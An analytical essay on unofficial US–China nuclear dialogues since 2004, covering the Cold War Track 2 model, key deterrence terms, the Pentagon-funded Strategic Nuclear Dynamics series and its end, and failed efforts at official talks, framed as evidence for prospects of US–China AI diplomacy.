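# US–China unofficial nuclear dialogues and what they predict for AI talks

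## Unofficial diplomacy, nuclear vocabulary and the question being tested

Since the early 2000s, American and Chinese specialists have met outside official diplomacy to discuss nuclear weapons. Participants have included academics, weapons scientists, retired generals and ambassadors, and serving officers and officials who speak only for themselves. The best-known series began in Beijing in 2004, with Pentagon funding, and ran until 2019. Its organizers hoped that the two governments would eventually take over the conversation. They had not done so when Santoro (2022) wrote in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the United States and China had never had an arms control relationship, or even a dedicated official dialogue on nuclear weapons. Santoro heads the Pacific Forum, a Honolulu institute that helped run the series.

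The approach came from the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists held unofficial talks for years before their governments signed the first treaties limiting their arsenals. Some of the institutions behind the US–China nuclear meetings now take part in US–China talks about artificial intelligence (AI), so the nuclear record is some evidence of what the AI talks can achieve. The strength of that evidence depends on what the Cold War method was and how closely China's situation resembled the Soviet Union's.

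### Who attends, and what they can promise

Diplomats sort meetings into tracks. Track 1 meetings are official, so the participants speak for their governments and can make agreements that commit the state. These meetings can be secret. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler 2014), a study for a research institute that works for the Pentagon, counts Henry Kissinger's secret trips to Beijing in the early 1970s as Track 1 because he was preparing a visit by President Nixon.

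Track 2 brings together academics, analysts and former officials, none of whom can commit a government to anything. In Track 1.5, serving officials or military officers join them in a private capacity. A colonel at a Track 1.5 meeting can explain a policy, try out an idea and send a memo home about the response, but nothing the colonel says is binding. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, this lack of official weight is useful because officials can depart from their talking points and float proposals before these enter the policy process. The nuclear meetings usually exclude the press, and participants agree not to attribute views to anyone by name.

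The border between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is vague. Wheeler finds no firm rule for it, and describes the Pentagon-funded meetings as starting close to Track 2 and becoming Track 1.5 as more officials came. The border is even vaguer on the Chinese side, where every institution that sent participants had some tie to the country's national security organizations. A Chinese "nongovernmental expert" may therefore be much closer to the state than an American professor is. Many writers, USIP among them, also use "back channel" for both unofficial tracks. Canadian Government Executive, a magazine on public administration, warns against treating Track 2 and backchannel diplomacy as the same thing. The difference matters because Kissinger, on his backchannel trips, could make promises that Track 2 participants cannot.

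The term "Track 2" dates from 1981, when the American diplomat Joseph Montville and his colleague William Davidson used it for unofficial talks that might ease conflicts such as the one between Israelis and Palestinians. They expected participants to be open-minded and often altruistic. Wheeler, who had seen how the China meetings went, treats that as an aspiration. Participants in those meetings came to promote their own views, and members of the American delegation often disagreed with one another in front of their hosts.

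Unofficial talks sometimes turn into official ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that organizes such meetings, cites the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of Track 2 discussions. More often, unofficial talks keep discussion of a subject going while governments are not discussing it. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organizations held a Track 2 meeting near Beijing on nuclear security, where US–China rivalry had derailed official work (NTI, 2026).

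### The Cold War method

Accounts of the American and Soviet scientists' work describe roughly the same sequence.

1. Experts from both countries meet repeatedly, until they know each other well enough to argue seriously.
2. They work out what each side's terms mean and which technical facts both accept.
3. They take the resulting ideas home to the people who make decisions.
4. The governments negotiate.

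Missile defense is the standard example. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming warheads. From 1957 American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian town that hosted the first one. A smaller US–Soviet study group, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, grew out of them. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) recounts that in talks in 1964 the Americans argued that a determined enemy could defeat an ABM system and that building one would set off a race between offense and defense. They proposed a treaty to limit such systems. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their own government. In 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two ABM sites.

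Accounts differ on how much of this was the scientists' doing. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, gives them a great deal of credit, including for a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, was impressed by a literature review in which people close to the negotiations credited Pugwash directly. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues instead that American experts worked out the theory of arms control at home, the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. On that account, the US government already supported the idea when the official talks began.

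The politicians also had their own reasons, which *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) details. President Johnson wanted to avoid the cost of an ABM race and feared that conservatives would attack him if the United States held back alone. The Soviets at first turned him down. Under Nixon, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted a large American system because he expected American technology to outclass anything the Soviets could build. In August 1969, the Senate approved money for the first phase only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system any time soon, and began to favor a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level.

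None of that required a Soviet physicist to change his mind. Soviet records are also too thin to show how much the scientists' advice counted in Moscow. The most defensible reading is that the experts supplied an argument and a workable proposal, and leaders adopted these once cost, domestic politics and hopes of advantage also favored doing so. The experts' contribution was real, but smaller than in the popular story. The ABM Treaty is the most famous success of unofficial diplomacy on nuclear weapons, so anyone who takes it as typical will expect too much of other unofficial talks.

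### The vocabulary, in a two-country case

Most of the arguments between American and Chinese experts depend on five terms, which a single hypothetical case can explain. Suppose country A has 1,000 nuclear warheads and country B has 100. If A attacks first, it can destroy 90 of B's warheads before B launches them. B then fires the remaining ten at A's cities. If A's leaders believe nothing they might win would justify losing those cities, B has a *second-strike capability*, meaning it can still retaliate after absorbing an attack. A, with its much larger arsenal, has one too. The two countries are therefore in *mutual vulnerability*, in which each can do unacceptable damage to the other even if the other attacks first.

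A's tenfold lead doesn't change this, because B cares about how many of its warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets. B can raise that number by putting missiles on trucks or submarines, without building more warheads.

Now suppose A builds a missile defense that can stop ten warheads. It would be nearly useless against all 100, but if A strikes first, it has to stop only the ten that survive, so B can no longer count on retaliating. In a crisis, B's leaders may feel that they must use their weapons or lose them. A's leaders can foresee this, which gives them a reason to strike first. In calmer times, B has a reason to build a few hundred more warheads. Because of these incentives, Cold War theorists such as Thomas Schelling could regard a purely defensive system as dangerous. Americans use *strategic stability* to mean a situation in which neither side has reason to strike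 first or to race to build more weapons. Chinese experts have often used the phrase much more broadly; Santoro reports that their definition covered all of foreign policy.

Suppose next that B promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. This is a *no-first-use* (NFU) pledge, which China has maintained since its first nuclear test in 1964. The pledge rules out little that B could sensibly do, since firing 100 warheads at a country with 1,000 would be suicidal. But it leaves B relying wholly on its second strike, so B will be very suspicious of A's missile defenses and of any accurate non-nuclear missiles that could hit B's launchers.

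B invites A to make the same pledge. A declines because it has promised to defend an ally, C, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy called *extended deterrence*. C lies close to B and fears B's conventional forces, and an NFU pledge would rule out a nuclear response to a conventional invasion. If A also declared publicly that it is vulnerable to B, C might wonder whether A would accept the loss of ten cities to defend it. For the United States, C is Japan or South Korea. According to Wheeler, American participants told their Chinese counterparts that declining the pledge is not a policy of striking first. Many of the Chinese experts who met a group of younger American analysts in Beijing in 2012 replied, in effect, that the promises to allies were themselves destabilizing.

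### How China differed from the Soviet Union

China was in B's position, but by the time of the ABM Treaty the Soviet Union was not. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part in later US–Soviet disarmament work, includes a chart showing the Soviet stockpile drawing level with the American one around 1972. The two countries built about 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads produced since 1945, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013).

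In the early years of the US–China dialogue, the Federation of American Scientists estimated China's stockpile at about 200 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has since grown to about 620. Breaking Defense (2025) reported total arsenals of 5,177 warheads for the United States and 5,459 for Russia. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China's expansion will bring parity with the United States. Even if China had 1,500 warheads in 2035, the Pentagon's highest projection, its stockpile would be less than half the size of today's US stockpile.

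Parity matters because it gives negotiators an obvious bargain. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept nothing except equal numbers of ABM sites, and equal numbers were easy to write into an agreement. No such bargain was available with China. An equal ceiling on warheads would have either required enormous American cuts or allowed an enormous Chinese buildup, while an unequal one would have required China to accept permanent inferiority.

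The United States and China also had no history of arms control to build on. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated limits on their forces for half a century. Their last treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that it bound only those two countries. According to Asia Times, Cold War stability rested on roughly symmetrical arsenals and on verification (checks that each state was keeping its agreements), and US–China relations have neither. Early in 2026, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) still described the United States and China as having no arms control agreement or risk reduction measures between them.

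Chinese accounts can sound more positive about past dialogues. *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (Li, 2011), by a physicist who had served on Chinese arms control delegations, describes nuclear dialogue with the United States at every level since the late 1980s, including official talks, and calls the record good. But its main examples, a test ban negotiation and a treaty review conference in the mid-1990s, involved many countries. China's experience of such treaties had also left it wary. Historians often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. According to Lawfare, Beijing saw that treaty as an attempt to stop China from developing nuclear weapons. When China signed a complete test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050.

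In 1996, Kubbig proposed that Pugwash take its method to China, and found the parallels with US–Soviet relations around 1960 "striking". Kubbig's study names three conditions behind the method's earlier success: a subject raised at the right moment, lasting networks of people, and a strategy of looking for common interests. Funders and patient organizers could supply the networks, but Kubbig already expected common interests to be hard to identify in China's case.

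### What would count as success

If the Cold War method also works between the United States and China, shared concepts should appear first, then official talks, then restraint or disclosure. Each stage needs a definition strict enough to make clear when it hasn't happened.

*Shared concepts* means that experts and officers on each side know what the other side means by a term, even where they disagree about policy. A joint dictionary is not enough to create this understanding. Li explains that Chinese nuclear scientists used the word *weishe* to mean "deterrence", while the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, used it to mean "coercion". American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2008, but three years later Li reported that the Second Artillery, which operated the PLA's land-based nuclear missiles, still did not fully accept it.

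*Official talks* means a series of meetings between governments, specifically about nuclear weapons, that continues even when the governments quarrel about something else. A single round, such as the arms control consultations of November 2023, counts only as a start.

*Restraint or disclosure* means a limit on weapons, or information that the other side lacked and can use. The clearest disclosure would be the size of China's arsenal, which China has never published. In September 2024, China notified the United States, France and some other countries before test-launching an intercontinental missile. This was a weak disclosure because it revealed only one event and nothing about the size of the force. In AI talks, the closest counterpart to a warhead count might be the amount of AI compute a country has, meaning the chips and processing power it uses to train and run its models.

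Even passing every test would not prove that the dialogues were responsible, for the same reasons that the ABM case is hard to interpret. Santoro calls the question of their real impact "most certainly unanswerable". It is easier to identify where the sequence stopped.

If the process stalls at one stage, that is only weak evidence that the earlier work failed. Experts control whether they meet and understand each other, but presidents and party leaders decide whether to negotiate. Leaders may refuse for reasons unrelated to the experts' work, and they may later change their minds. Moscow turned down Johnson's proposal, for example, but the American and Soviet scientists' effort ended in a treaty a few years later. Some of the benefits also do not depend on a treaty. An American official who knows that a PLA officer may hear "deterrence" as a threat will word a message differently in a crisis.

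People who know the dialogues well disagree about how much such benefits are worth on their own. In 2014, Wheeler thought the dialogues added to American understanding only slowly and modestly, but deserved to continue because they also trained people and kept contact going when official channels froze. In 2022, Santoro thought it would be "almost pointless" to revive them unless both sides treated official talks as the goal. As evidence, Santoro notes that decades of contact between American and Russian experts neither prevented nor limited the collapse of relations between their countries, which casts some doubt on the Cold War model itself.

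## The Strategic Nuclear Dynamics dialogue from 2004 to its end and partial revival

The series that Wheeler and Santoro assessed grew out of an informal roundtable in Beijing in 2002, convened by Bates Gill, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Gill and other participants then pressed Washington for regular meetings. The George W. Bush administration was receptive. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted the two countries to "demystify" themselves to each other, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that works on weapons of mass destruction, agreed to fund them.

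*Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020), a retrospective by American and Chinese participants, reports that the two sides met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. DTRA spent about $5 million over those years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. The 22 meetings don't include a March 2017 session in Washington, which *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll 2020) mentions briefly.

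CSIS ran the American side for the first couple of years, and the Pacific Forum later took the main role. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, convened the Hawaii meetings. The main Chinese host was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), founded by Chinese military officers who were on leave or retired from active duty. The Beijing meetings, called the Strategic Nuclear Dynamics dialogue, gave Americans access to influential people, and CFISS also arranged meetings with senior generals and a vice foreign minister. The Hawaii meetings were less formal, had a larger share of academics and left more time to discuss concepts.

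Participants remember the dialogue's purpose differently. Roberts, who attended most of the meetings and was a Pentagon official for nuclear policy from 2009 to 2013, recalls that it began without clearly defined objectives, only a wish to find out what was possible. Santoro and Gromoll, who also took part in many rounds, say that laying the groundwork for official talks was an essential goal. The results look better when judged against the purpose Roberts describes.

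### How a meeting worked

The last Beijing meeting, in August 2017, shows the dialogue's mature format. *Check Your Expectations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro 2017) describes a two-day meeting of some 80 people. The opening remarks came from a retired American admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces and a retired Chinese general who had run the defense ministry's foreign affairs office. Eight sessions followed, most of them 90 minutes long, each with a moderator and one main speaker or discussant from each country. In one, an American explained how the Trump administration's review of nuclear policy was likely to proceed, and a Chinese scholar responded. In the next, a PLA senior colonel explained China's military reforms, and an American professor responded. The day before the meeting, a smaller group had spent half a day on possible "rules of the road" for nuclear weapons, space and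 cyberspace.

The organizers opened each meeting by reminding participants of the private-capacity rule, but this was not enough to produce frank discussion. In the first years, participants presented formal papers and took questions, and Santoro and Gromoll remember the Chinese arriving with "stilted, pre-cooked talking points".

The organizers tried several ways around this. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue Phase V* (Glosny and Twomey 2010) describes the May 2010 meeting in Hawaii, where the first topic was the complete abolition of nuclear weapons, a subject so remote from current policy that the usual talking points were useless. Small breakout groups then discussed what a dozen terms meant, and were told not to seek agreed definitions. They found that some American terms from the 1950s had been translated into Chinese, and that Chinese experts now used them with Americans without their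 full meaning.

Breakout groups could also test proposals. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VIII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2014) describes three groups in Hawaii that considered nine confidence-building measures. In one draft statement, both governments would acknowledge that a conventional attack on nuclear systems could justify nuclear retaliation, and would promise not to make such attacks. Some Americans thought this would encourage China to mix its nuclear and conventional missiles. The Chinese thought it might violate their no-first-use pledge, because it accepted a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The group cut the statement down until the two sides would merely "acknowledge that they understand the escalation risk". Through the exercise, each side learned which words the other could not accept, and why.

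In tabletop exercises, participants acted out an imagined crisis. The Chinese at first vetoed discussing escalation. They later agreed to study a nuclear crisis, and both sides thought discussion would be freer if the countries were fictitious, or were India and Pakistan. One exercise dealt with a collapse of the North Korean government. When the Chinese players had to say what China would do at a critical point, they asked what the United States would recommend. They later explained privately that North Korea would cause trouble if it learned of such a conversation. Chinese participants also said that any American intervention there would have to resemble the 1991 Gulf War, with limited aims and no regime change. Santoro and Gromoll thought this candor might be unprecedented.

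Participants often continued in the hallway to discuss points from the sessions. Chinese participants, for example, would stop Americans to warn them that Japan was deceiving the United States and might drag it into a war.

Before each meeting, the American organizers consulted US officials about timing, topics and messages. Afterwards they wrote reports for DTRA and published only some of them. Glosny and colleagues write that both governments routinely received briefings on the results. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from Americans whose work DTRA funded. The fullest Chinese account is a chapter by Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, in *Taking Stock*.

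### Who came

Twenty-nine people attended the first meeting, in April 2004. From 2009, attendance at the Beijing meetings grew to more than 80. Yao describes a Chinese team that represented almost the whole nuclear policy community: officers from the PLA's headquarters and academies, diplomats, weapons scientists, and academics. The Americans sent officials from the departments of Defense, State and Energy, along with retired four-star commanders. The Hawaii meetings remained smaller. Eight Chinese and more than 20 American participants came in 2010, and a record 13 Chinese and more than 25 Americans came in 2014.

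The most important newcomers were officers from the Second Artillery, later the Rocket Force, because they would carry out any order to use China's land-based nuclear missiles. None took part in the first few meetings. Yao says they first came in 2009, as observers in the back row, and Santoro and Gromoll remember them sitting against the wall and rarely speaking. Later they moved to the conference table and presented papers, first the retired officers and then serving ones. This is hard to check from outside, because the published list for August 2017 has only about 50 names for a meeting of some 80 people, and none of them has a stated Rocket Force affiliation.

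The rank of the Chinese delegation also depended on politics. Early in 2010, China froze military contacts with the United States over an arms sale to Taiwan. The Hawaii meeting still went ahead that May, with a lower-ranking Chinese team. According to Glosny and Twomey, most participants found it the most open meeting so far. This is good evidence that unofficial talks can continue during a break in official ones, at least when the break is short.

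### What they told each other

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years for regular participants to trust each other enough to speak freely. By 2008, Chinese participants were arguing in front of the Americans about whether China should keep its no-first-use pledge. According to Yao, two briefings stood out for the Chinese. The Americans explained how the United States and Russia verified their treaties, and Hu Side, whom Yao calls China's top nuclear scientist, gave a substantial briefing on the modernization of China's arsenal.

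In the most alarming exchange, Chinese participants suggested that destroying American satellites would de-escalate a war. They reasoned that US forces depend on satellites even for conventional operations, so the United States would have to back down if it lost them quickly. The Americans replied that this would be highly escalatory and might even warrant a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed incredulous. Santoro and Gromoll, who give no date for the exchange, say it led both sides to take the links between space, cyberspace and nuclear war much more seriously.

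This is probably the best argument for the dialogue. A commander who held the Chinese view could have escalated a war while trying to end it. But the people who heard the correction were experts, and neither Santoro and Gromoll nor Roberts reports that it changed any PLA plan. Chinese opinion was also not uniform. At the 2014 Hawaii meeting, one Chinese expert suggested that China and Russia could destroy GPS satellites to weaken US missile defenses. Glosny and colleagues note that other Chinese participants recognized such attacks as profoundly escalatory.

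Sometimes the two sides found a misunderstanding but did not resolve it. At the same 2014 meeting, a Chinese participant listed steps that a PLA textbook suggests for showing resolve in a crisis, including raising the alert level of nuclear forces, test-firing missiles close to or over an opponent, and announcing nuclear targets. The Americans said that such steps could start the escalation they were meant to prevent, but the Chinese rejected this.

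Candor could even backfire. American participants warned that keeping China's nuclear missiles near conventional ones endangered both countries, because the United States might hit the nuclear missiles by accident. In 2014 the Chinese side flatly denied mixing the two. But Roberts recalls that in the later years of the dialogue, Chinese participants said American worries had made them more confident in their decision to put the missiles together. They had taken those worries as a sign that the arrangement was a good deterrent.

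### Two accounts of the decline

Yao and Roberts each divide the dialogue into three phases. In the first, which both describe in much the same way, each side explained its policies, and the participants got to know each other and spent a lot of time on vocabulary. In the second, they took on more subjects and began to reveal debates at home. In the third, the dialogue lost momentum.

Yao and Roberts differ about when and why it did. Yao dates the "golden times" from 2009, when Obama's support for nuclear disarmament encouraged the Chinese, to 2017, when the Trump administration took office and relations deteriorated rapidly. Roberts thinks the limits were already becoming clear in 2009. By then the experts had compiled a long list of misperceptions and found that leaders seemed to have little interest in correcting them. To the Americans, China's leaders appeared to prefer having a grievance.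 The Chinese were disappointed that their concerns had not changed US policy. Parts of the conversation also became repetitive because newcomers needed to hear the basics again.

Yao's and Roberts's accounts can be reconciled. Yao mainly describes how many people came and how much they discussed, while Roberts asks whether any of it affected decisions. Attendance and discussion could flourish even as the dialogue's influence on decisions stalled.

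The 2017 meeting complicates both versions. It took place seven months into the Trump administration, yet Cossa and colleagues describe a cooperative mood with few of the usual complaints, and their hosts at CFISS wanted to deepen and expand the dialogue. Relations among the participants had evidently not broken down, but Beijing never hosted the series again.

### How it ended

Late in the summer of 2018, the Chinese organizers told the Americans that they were not ready to hold that autumn's Beijing meeting. According to Yao, they postponed it because the United States had sanctioned the PLA's weapons development department and its head. The next Hawaii round took place in May 2019 according to Santoro and Gromoll, or in June according to Yao. For the first time in several years, no Rocket Force officers came. Santoro and Gromoll were unsure why, but thought trouble with US immigration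 and customs was a more likely reason than a protest against the sanctions. The Chinese side told them that the PLA would take part again when the dialogues resumed.

When the Chinese side did not commit to hosting in autumn 2019 either, DTRA consulted other US agencies and gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule. They missed the deadline. Academics from both countries did meet in Beijing that autumn for a smaller Track 2 discussion, so the difficulty was probably getting approval for the larger meeting with officers and officials.

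The accounts disagree about when the dialogue ended. Roberts writes that DTRA ended its support in 2019, while Yao writes that DTRA formally terminated both series in March 2020. Santoro and Gromoll say that the American side suspended the dialogue in 2019, but also describe the deadline the following March. DTRA most likely decided in 2019 to stop unless something changed, then made the decision final in March 2020 because nothing had changed.

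They also differ about who was responsible. In Yao's account, the Chinese had only postponed the dialogue, which US sanctions and treatment of Chinese travelers had made hard for them, and the United States then ended it. Santoro and Gromoll emphasize that the Chinese failed to host, sent less senior people and refused to move to official talks. Roberts mentions these reasons and adds that some officials felt Washington had to carry out its threat to end the unofficial talks if China kept refusing official ones, and that DTRA wanted to spend the money on dialogues with allies. Strictly speaking, the Americans ended the series, since they stopped paying for it, but by then the Chinese had not hosted their half for more than two years.

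### The participants' verdicts

In September 2020 about a dozen experts from each country met online to assess the dialogue. In *Taking Stock*, which came out of that workshop, Roberts concludes that the dialogue was a success and exceeded expectations. According to Roberts, the Americans learned the content and logic of China's nuclear strategy, explained their own, corrected misperceptions and tried out a few policy ideas. The meetings also helped newly appointed officials learn the subject quickly and trained younger experts on both sides.

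Roberts lists four disappointments. The participants did not agree on what endangered strategic stability or how to reduce the risks. They did not develop a realistic and positive idea of the future military relationship. They did not bring about official talks, and they left many useful topics unexplored.

Lewis Dunn, a former US arms control ambassador who attended many of the sessions, is harsher. In a separate chapter, Dunn writes that nearly two decades of mostly unofficial dialogue had done too little to stop the two countries sliding toward confrontation. Dunn credits the meetings with building trust, though less as time went on, and with giving Americans some insight into Chinese thinking. But the participants were better at identifying disagreements than at finding ways to narrow them. For example, American and Chinese experts gave parallel briefings on missile defense but never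 followed them with a joint study. They also failed to build on what they had agreed at earlier meetings and kept returning to the same complaints.

Roberts and Dunn blame different things for the dialogue's failures. Roberts wanted official talks, which depended on governments, while Dunn's criticism concerned joint studies and a record of agreed points, which were largely within the experts' own control. Dunn's criticism is therefore more useful to anyone designing another dialogue. Roberts's account partly supports it. In his account, the middle years went well partly because analysts produced new work between meetings, and momentum faded partly because that work stopped.

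Santoro and Gromoll call the result a "mixed success". They also consider the complaint that China gained more from the dialogue because the Americans disclosed far more than the Chinese. They answer that most of the American information was already public, while what the Chinese offered was rare, so the United States received less information but what it received was more significant. That is plausible, although the organizers of a dialogue have an obvious interest in thinking so. Yao calls the two series "successful and fruitful", and says each side had learned enough of the other's terms and traditions to communicate substantially better.

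Roberts's closing chapter on the workshop shows that the Americans and Chinese assessed the benefits similarly but had expected different things. The Chinese valued having experts who could explain American policy to their leaders, and thought an unrealistic American desire for official talks had put those benefits at risk. Both groups saw value in resuming the dialogue, and the Chinese proposed joint analysis, crisis-management exercises and work on new technologies. The Americans stressed that the PLA, including the Rocket Force, would have to take part.

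After 15 years of meetings, Roberts still could not say whether China's leaders had chosen a different nuclear course, whether the PLA or the Communist Party was driving the growth of the arsenal, or whether no-first-use still guided military planning. He concedes in the chapter that the dialogue had not settled the American debate about where China's nuclear forces were heading. The participants had learned much more about how Chinese experts reasoned about nuclear weapons than about what China's leaders would decide.

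### The Shanghai meeting of 2024 and other channels

American participants put some of the same questions to Chinese experts in March 2024, at a two-day meeting in a Shanghai hotel. Reuters' *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024) is the main public account. Santoro organized the American side of about half a dozen former officials and scholars. The Chinese sent scholars and analysts, including several former PLA officers. The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part. The revival was a much smaller, Track 2 version of the old Beijing gathering.

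The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese said it would not. Santoro said they were "absolutely convinced" that China could win such a war by conventional means. They also said that China still held to no-first-use and did not want nuclear parity with the United States. Santoro summed up their position as "Nothing has changed, business as usual, you guys are exaggerating". The Chinese gave no specifics about their modernization program. Lyle Morris, another American delegate, confirmed Santoro's description. The Chinese delegates and defense ministry did not respond to Reuters.

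This assurance is weak. The Chinese participants could not commit their government, and when the Americans asked what China would do if it were losing, they answered that it would win. Chinese experts had made the same argument at the 2010 Hawaii meeting. According to Glosny and Twomey, they said that China's conventional strength made defeat unlikely, and so China was unlikely to be tempted to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon disagreed, and had said in October 2023 that China would consider nuclear use if a conventional defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule.

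A notice from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), describes a discussion with Santoro that January about the different priorities Americans and Chinese bring to the Pacific Forum's dialogue. CFISS, that dialogue's old Beijing host, also holds a broader security dialogue with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The committee's *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* describes the 15th round, in Guizhou in October 2025. NTI has begun a two-year project with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies on how each country misreads and reacts to the other's nuclear decisions. In November 2026, NTI also reported talks in Beijing on preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. The organizers describe the Americans in these newer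 channels as former officials and outside experts, and do not mention the serving nuclear officers whose presence had distinguished the old series.

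## Attempts to turn unofficial nuclear talks into official ones

The United States was asking China for official nuclear talks before the experts' dialogue began in 2004, and it kept asking throughout the dialogue. Leaders have agreed to such talks more than once, but very few have taken place.

| Date | What the governments agreed | What took place |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | A high-level nuclear dialogue | No dialogue |
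| April 2006 | An official nuclear dialogue, in American accounts; Chinese accounts mention only a US proposal | No regular dialogue between the nuclear commands |
| April 2008 | A second session of a defense ministry seminar | The first session only |
| 2010–2016 | Nothing; China did not take up US invitations | No official dialogue |
| November 2023 | Arms control consultations | One round; China suspended the consultations in July 2024 |
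| 2026, before November | No public agreement | Quiet contacts alongside multilateral meetings |
| November 19, 2026 | A dialogue among China, Russia and the United States on reducing nuclear risks | No reported meeting by early December |

None of these contacts grew into a series that could survive a quarrel about something else.

### Summit promises from 1997 to 2008

The first official nuclear contacts were between weapons laboratories. According to Wheeler, American weapons scientists were first invited to China's nuclear weapons facilities in 1991, and formal exchanges ran from 1994 to 1998. The United States ended them amid a congressional committee's allegations that China had spied on American nuclear laboratories. Roberts recalls that in the early years of the unofficial dialogue, Chinese experts cited this episode as proof that confidence has to start with leaders, and that cooperation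 between specialists can otherwise do harm. The Americans argued that specialists could build confidence, which would then spread to leaders.

In 1997 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to seek a "constructive strategic partnership", with a high-level nuclear dialogue as one step toward it, but China was then reluctant to hold the dialogue. Accounts of the early failures disagree about the years. Roberts describes the 1997 summit in one passage but lists failed agreements from 1991, 1996 and 2006 in another. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) reports an American speaker's complaint that every new administration between 1989 and 2002 had tried and failed to engage China on nuclear issues. The 1997 agreement is the best documented of the early ones, because Roberts names the presidents and describes the terms.

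Accounts of the next attempt differ on whether China agreed to an official dialogue, and so on whether it broke a promise. Roberts writes that President George W. Bush and President Hu Jintao agreed in April 2006 to start an official nuclear dialogue. Santoro and Gromoll call this a commitment that China "never honored". Yao, in the volume that Roberts edited, describes only a suggestion by Bush that the United States invite General Jing Zhiyuan, who commanded the Second Artillery, and set up a dialogue between Jing and the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. In *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen* (2024), Zhang, a researcher at the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank, also describes a proposal but dates it to 2005.

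"Never honored" is somewhat harsh, because the two defense ministries did hold an experts' seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon in April 2008. Yao says this was partly because the Americans had asked so often. They agreed to hold a second session, but later that year Washington approved an arms sale to Taiwan, China suspended military exchanges in general, and the session never took place.

### The Obama administration's invitation

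The Obama administration invited China's comments while preparing its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which a new administration sets out its nuclear policy, but China declined. The published review named strategic stability with China as a goal, and the administration invited China to a sustained, high-level dialogue on it. By 2013, according to Roberts, the administration had waited two years for an answer.

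Chinese participants in the unofficial meetings later said they had not fully understood what the United States wanted to discuss. Some blamed the administration for never defining strategic stability precisely. This complaint was partly an excuse, but even the experts had needed four or five years to work out what each side meant by its basic terms. Washington was also not fully prepared for China to accept official talks. At the February 2015 meeting in Beijing, one American participant said the US side needed to do more groundwork in case China did.

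Hopes were highest after June 2013, when Obama and Xi Jinping met at the Sunnylands estate in California and endorsed a "new type" of relationship between major powers. Many Chinese participants told Santoro and Gromoll that they would recommend accepting the American offer. The organizers were ready to draft an agenda for official talks, but Beijing still did not agree.

By 2015 the American organizers had subtitled their report "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue". According to Cossa and colleagues, the Chinese replied that conditions were not ripe. They indicated that an official dialogue would be impossible if China had to reveal exact numbers for its current and planned arsenal, and that it should be between the two defense ministries rather than between Strategic Command and the Second Artillery. The second condition ruled out the contact between commanders that Bush had proposed.

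The Americans warned that the opportunity was closing. They wanted official talks under way before Obama left office so that the next president would inherit them, but none had started by then. Pacific Forum's *In Search of Organizing Principle* (2017) describes Americans who still regretted China's earlier refusals and hoped Beijing would be more willing to talk to the Trump administration.

### China's reasons

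The explanation that best fits China's behavior is that it did not want to disclose information about its nuclear forces. Chinese participants expected American officials to press them about the size of those forces and plans for new ones, and they thought official talks would become adversarial because they were unwilling to answer. Experts speaking privately can decline such questions without causing the kind of dispute that a government creates by repeatedly refusing to answer in official talks.

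Chinese participants also said that they did not want nuclear weapons to become the "centerpiece" of the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow. A Chinese speaker in 2015 argued that the two economies depended on each other so much that a nuclear exchange was unthinkable. On this view, formal nuclear talks would create the adversarial relationship that made such talks necessary. American participants thought that delaying talks was the greater risk. They pointed to the sudden collapse of US–Russia relations over Ukraine in 2014 as a reason to start talking while relations were still good.

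Finally, the Chinese argued that official talks on strategic stability made no sense between countries with such unequal arsenals. The imbalance did rule out equal limits, but it is a weak reason to refuse all talks, since a country with a small arsenal also needs to know how the other side would interpret its actions in a crisis. Chinese experts regularly attended meetings on that subject, which suggests they agreed.

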